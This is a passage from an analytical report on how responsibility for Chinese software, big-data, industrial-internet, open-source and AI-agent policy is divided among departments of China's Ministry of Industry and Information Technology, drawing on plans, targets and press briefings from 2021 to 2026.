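The announcement doesn't name a department, but the measures closely follow a programme that Vice-Minister Zhang Yunming described at a press conference in April. Xie Cun, head of the Information and Communications Development Department, was also on the panel. China then had 1,882 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity, according to MIIT, or 1,882 billion billion half-precision operations per second. It had also built more than 70 high-capacity network routes around its computing hubs in two years. The similarity to the April programme,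 Xie's presence on the panel and the June opinions make the communications department the most likely lead on the July measures. The Electronic Information Department is probably also involved in the work on connections between processors, because chip and server makers have to build them into their products.

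## The Information Technology Development Department: software and industrial platforms

The Information Technology Development Department promotes software companies, whose products range from operating systems and databases to the programs that run factories, and encourages manufacturers to use information technology. The term for the second job in Chinese policy is the merging of informatization and industrialization (两化融合). The two jobs support each other because factories buy Chinese software and developers need access to factories to improve it.

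### The three plans of 2021

On 30 November 2021, MIIT published five-year plans for software, big data and merging information technology with industry, all running to the end of 2025. Xie Shaofeng, then the department's head, presented them.

| Measure | Starting point | Target for 2025 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software revenue | 8.16 trillion yuan (2020) | more than 14 trillion yuan | 15.48 trillion yuan (2025) |
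| Use of digital design tools | 73% (2020) | 85% | 86.3% (June 2026) |
| Key processes under numerical control | 52.1% (2020) | 68% | 69.5% (June 2026) |
| Use of industrial internet platforms | 17.5% (October 2021) | 45% | unclear |
| Size of the big-data industry | roughly 1 trillion yuan (2020, implied by the growth target) | more than 3 trillion yuan | unclear |

The software industry beat its revenue target by about 10%. Revenue grew by an average of nearly 14% a year, against a target of at least 12%. The target in MIIT's software plan covers only larger companies, while MIIT's 2025 figure covers the whole industry, so the two may not be exactly comparable.

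The results for factories are closer to the targets. MIIT's figures for design tools and numerical control date from six months after the deadline. If both measures rose at their average pace since 2020, they were almost exactly on target at the end of 2025, so the ministry may have narrowly met or missed either one.

It is unclear whether industrial platform use reached 45%, the target in MIIT's plan for merging information technology with industry. That target was demanding because it required a rise of more than six percentage points a year. The ministry's next target, more than 55% by 2028, is consistent with the earlier one having been met or nearly met, but doesn't prove it.

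### Closing the gaps in Chinese software

The software plan gave priority to products on which other software or whole industries depend. It listed six weak areas: operating systems, databases, development tools, design and simulation programs, chip-design software, and the programs that control industrial machines. For chip-design software, it called for joint research by toolmakers, chip designers and chip factories. This work depends on the industry that the Electronic Information Department oversees, even though the tools are software.

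Officials often repeat the slogan "good software comes from use" (好软件是用出来的). A new design program has few users to report its faults, and engineers avoid it because of those faults. To address this, the department asks manufacturers to open real tasks to Chinese software and work with the developers. The plan also encouraged local governments to subsidise the first use of new products. Under a 2020 State Council policy, key software companies pay no corporate income tax for five years and 10% after that, according to China Electronics News (2021).

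In 2021, Wang Weiwei, then head of the department's software division, told the same newspaper that China still lacked breakthroughs in two parts of industrial design software: 3D geometry engines, which calculate shapes, and constraint solvers, which keep a design consistent when an engineer changes one part. By August 2026, MIIT was calling Chinese 3D design and simulation programs competitive. It also said Huawei's HarmonyOS was the world's third-largest phone operating system and that China had more database products than any other country. The number of products is a poor measure of how many banks or factories rely on them, and the ministry gave no market shares for the design programs.

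### Big data and the National Data Administration

The big-data plan combined industrial policy with rules for a market in data. MIIT wanted companies to collect more data from research, production and sales, and it planned national databases for industry. It also wanted standards for data ownership, valuation and trading. Xie compared data to oil and pointed to new data exchanges in Beijing and Shanghai.

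China created the National Data Administration in 2023 and gave it duties from the Cyberspace Administration and the National Development and Reform Commission, including the national big-data strategy and the basic rules for data markets. The reorganisation plan listed no duties from MIIT, so there is no clear evidence that the Information Technology Development Department formally handed over any big-data work, although the parts of its 2021 plan on data ownership and trading now fall within the new body's remit.

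MIIT does not seem to have published a direct successor to the big-data plan, but it has kept working on factory data. In August 2026 it described a programme to turn skilled workers' experience, production know-how and inspection methods into usable data.

### The "AI + Software" plan

As of early December 2026, MIIT also does not seem to have published a five-year software plan for 2026–2030. The nearest successor is the "AI + Software" action plan of 11 September 2026. Wang Weiwei, by then a deputy head of the department, presented it, which makes it fairly clear that the department leads on the plan.

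The main targets for 2028 are:

- AI coding tools and development platforms in use at 20,000 larger software companies
- 100 projects to upgrade software companies with AI
- 100 model applications of agent software in key industries
- at least five new high-quality open-source projects

China had more than 40,000 larger software companies in 2020, so the first target would cover fewer than half that many. *我国力争到2030年关键软件全面实现智能化升级* (Zhou and Li, 2026) reports that MIIT wants AI features in all "key software" by 2030.

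The older plan aimed mainly to fill gaps and increase revenue, while the new one responds to a change in how companies make and sell software. Wang said that coding tools now help at every stage, from identifying users' needs to testing and maintenance, that software is starting to complete tasks by itself, and that companies are selling capabilities instead of products. The plan encourages companies to redesign jobs and train staff as they adopt AI.

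Some of the support will come from special government funds and from recognition of "first-version" software (首版次), which helps new products find their first customers. MIIT also plans to use open competitions for key tasks. The Science and Technology Department seems to coordinate these competitions, so a software company may have to deal with that department even when the policy comes from the software department.

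### Two plans for the industrial internet

The industrial internet is split between departments because it includes both networks and software. Suppose a sensor measures the vibration of an air compressor. A network carries the readings to a platform, which stores them and runs an app that warns when the machine is likely to fail. Carrying the data is close to telecommunications, while the platform and app are software. In 2021, Jiang Mingtao, then a deputy head of the software department, described the general platform layer as essentially an operating system for industry.

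MIIT published two plans for the industrial internet in January 2026. The Information Technology Development Department very probably led the first, an action plan for industrial internet platforms for 2026–2028, because it signed MIIT's official explanation of the plan. The second, a plan to combine the industrial internet with AI, carries the document code of the Information and Communications Administration.

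China's action plan for industrial internet platforms calls for more than 450 influential platforms by 2028, up from more than 340, and over 120 million connected industrial devices, up from over 100 million, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan to boost high-quality development of industrial internet platforms* (2026). China had about 70 million connected devices in 2020, so the plan would allow growth to slow. Securities Daily's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Industrial Internet Platforms Issued* (2026) lists three types of platform that MIIT wants to expand, which are professional, industry-specific and collaborative.

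The AI plan starts with industrial networks, which it aims for 50,000 companies to have upgraded by 2028. An upgraded network could carry more of the data that AI needs, but a factory would still need software to use the data.

The boundary is less strict in practice, since both plans promote AI in factories. Fujian's industry and information technology department uses a single notice to carry out both, telling city authorities to develop platforms, upgrade networks, supply computing power, and coordinate industry, communications and data. A manufacturer in Fujian can therefore start with the same local industry office for either plan, but a company that wants to influence national policy needs to know which ministry department is responsible for each part.

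### Open-source policy

Anyone can use and modify open-source software under its licence. It appeals to MIIT partly because Chinese companies can build on shared code instead of each writing their own, and partly because it can reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. The 2021 software plan called for two or three internationally influential open-source communities and more than ten high-quality projects by 2025. It also supported Chinese foundations for managing projects and Chinese sites for hosting code.

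The software department has the best claim to lead open-source policy. Its 2021 plan covered open source, and Wang answered the question about the subject at the launch. "AI + Software" now includes open source too.

MIIT reported that a national foundation had more than 50 projects in incubation by July 2026. This doesn't show that the 2021 target was met, since a project in incubation may not be high-quality or widely used. MIIT also counted more than 1.35 billion devices, including phones, computers, cars and household appliances, in the ecosystem of OpenHarmony, the open-source system related to Huawei's HarmonyOS.

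The platform plan extends open source to factory software. It calls for a dedicated community within an existing national organisation, and for projects to use licences with Chinese text, such as the Mulan licences. China Electronics News (2026) explained that open-source projects for industrial platforms had no common home and that some technology still depended heavily on foreign sources. The same article presents the plan as open to foreign-funded companies on equal terms, provided security is protected. That condition could matter to foreign companies because it leaves officials room to decide how equal the terms are.

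### Where software ends and large models begin

AI coding tools run on large models, but the "AI + Software" plan, which the Information Technology Development Department presented, treats them as a way to make software. The plan also supports using models to search existing programs for security holes and other faults. A company that sells coding tools should therefore look to this department first for relevant policy.

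It is harder to tell which department is responsible for industrial agents. The "AI + Software" plan calls for agents that are safe, behave in ways others can check, and take part in production and management. It would fund better development tools and help agents connect to the systems companies already use. It also proposes an app store for agents and a library of "skills", which are packages that equip an agent for particular tasks. These are all software products, so the software department probably leads on them.

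But the "AI + Manufacturing" opinions, which the Science and Technology Department very likely drafted, have their own target for industrial agents. Neither policy states whether one agent can count towards both targets. The software department is the better contact for developing and selling an agent, while the Science and Technology Department is better for AI standards that apply to it.

Open-source model communities also cross the boundary. By July 2026, MIIT's national AI community had more than 11 million users and hosted over 70,000 models, and Chinese open-source models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide. The ministry reported these figures among its software results, which suggests that it treats the community as part of open-source policy and that the software department leads. I found no similar sign that the software department leads development of the models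 themselves, which fits better with the Science and Technology Department's work.

The ministry discussed many of these subjects together at a meeting in Hangzhou on 22 October 2026. The agenda included open source, agent software, industrial data, the national AI community, computing power and industrial internet platforms. The published summary suggests that MIIT wants to coordinate this work, but it doesn't name the departments that lead each part.

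### Liu Yulin and the August 2026 briefing

One press report seems to contradict this division. When Liu Yulin answered a question about basic and industrial software at a government briefing on 26 August 2026, Beijing Daily gave Liu's title as head of the Information and Communications Development Department, the similarly named telecommunications department. The reporter could have confused the two departments, or MIIT could have moved software from one to the other.

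A simple mix-up over Liu's title is unlikely. China Electronics News (2026) printed the questions and answers and gave Liu the same title. So did Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), which reports Liu's comments on 6G, a subject that fits the telecommunications department. The post had also recently become vacant. According to MIIT, Xie Cun still held it on 21 April, but another issue of China Electronics News (2026) shows that Xie was head of the Information and Communications Administration by 20 July.

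There is little sign that duties changed either. Liu also answered a question about electronics manufacturing, which belongs to the Electronic Information Department. The only other panel members were Vice-Minister Xin Guobin and Yao Jun, head of the Planning Department. Yao answered a question about raw materials, which have their own department. Each official seems to have covered several departments, with Liu speaking for electronics, software and communications. Two weeks later, Wang Weiwei presented the "AI + Software" plan as a deputy head of the Information Technology Development Department.

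On present evidence, Liu's title is probably correct and software remains with the Information Technology Development Department, but all three outlets may have copied the title from the same official list. A notice of Liu's appointment would confirm the title, and an updated list of departmental duties would show whether any software work had moved. As this briefing shows, a speaker's title may not identify the lead department, especially when a small panel has to answer for the whole ministry.
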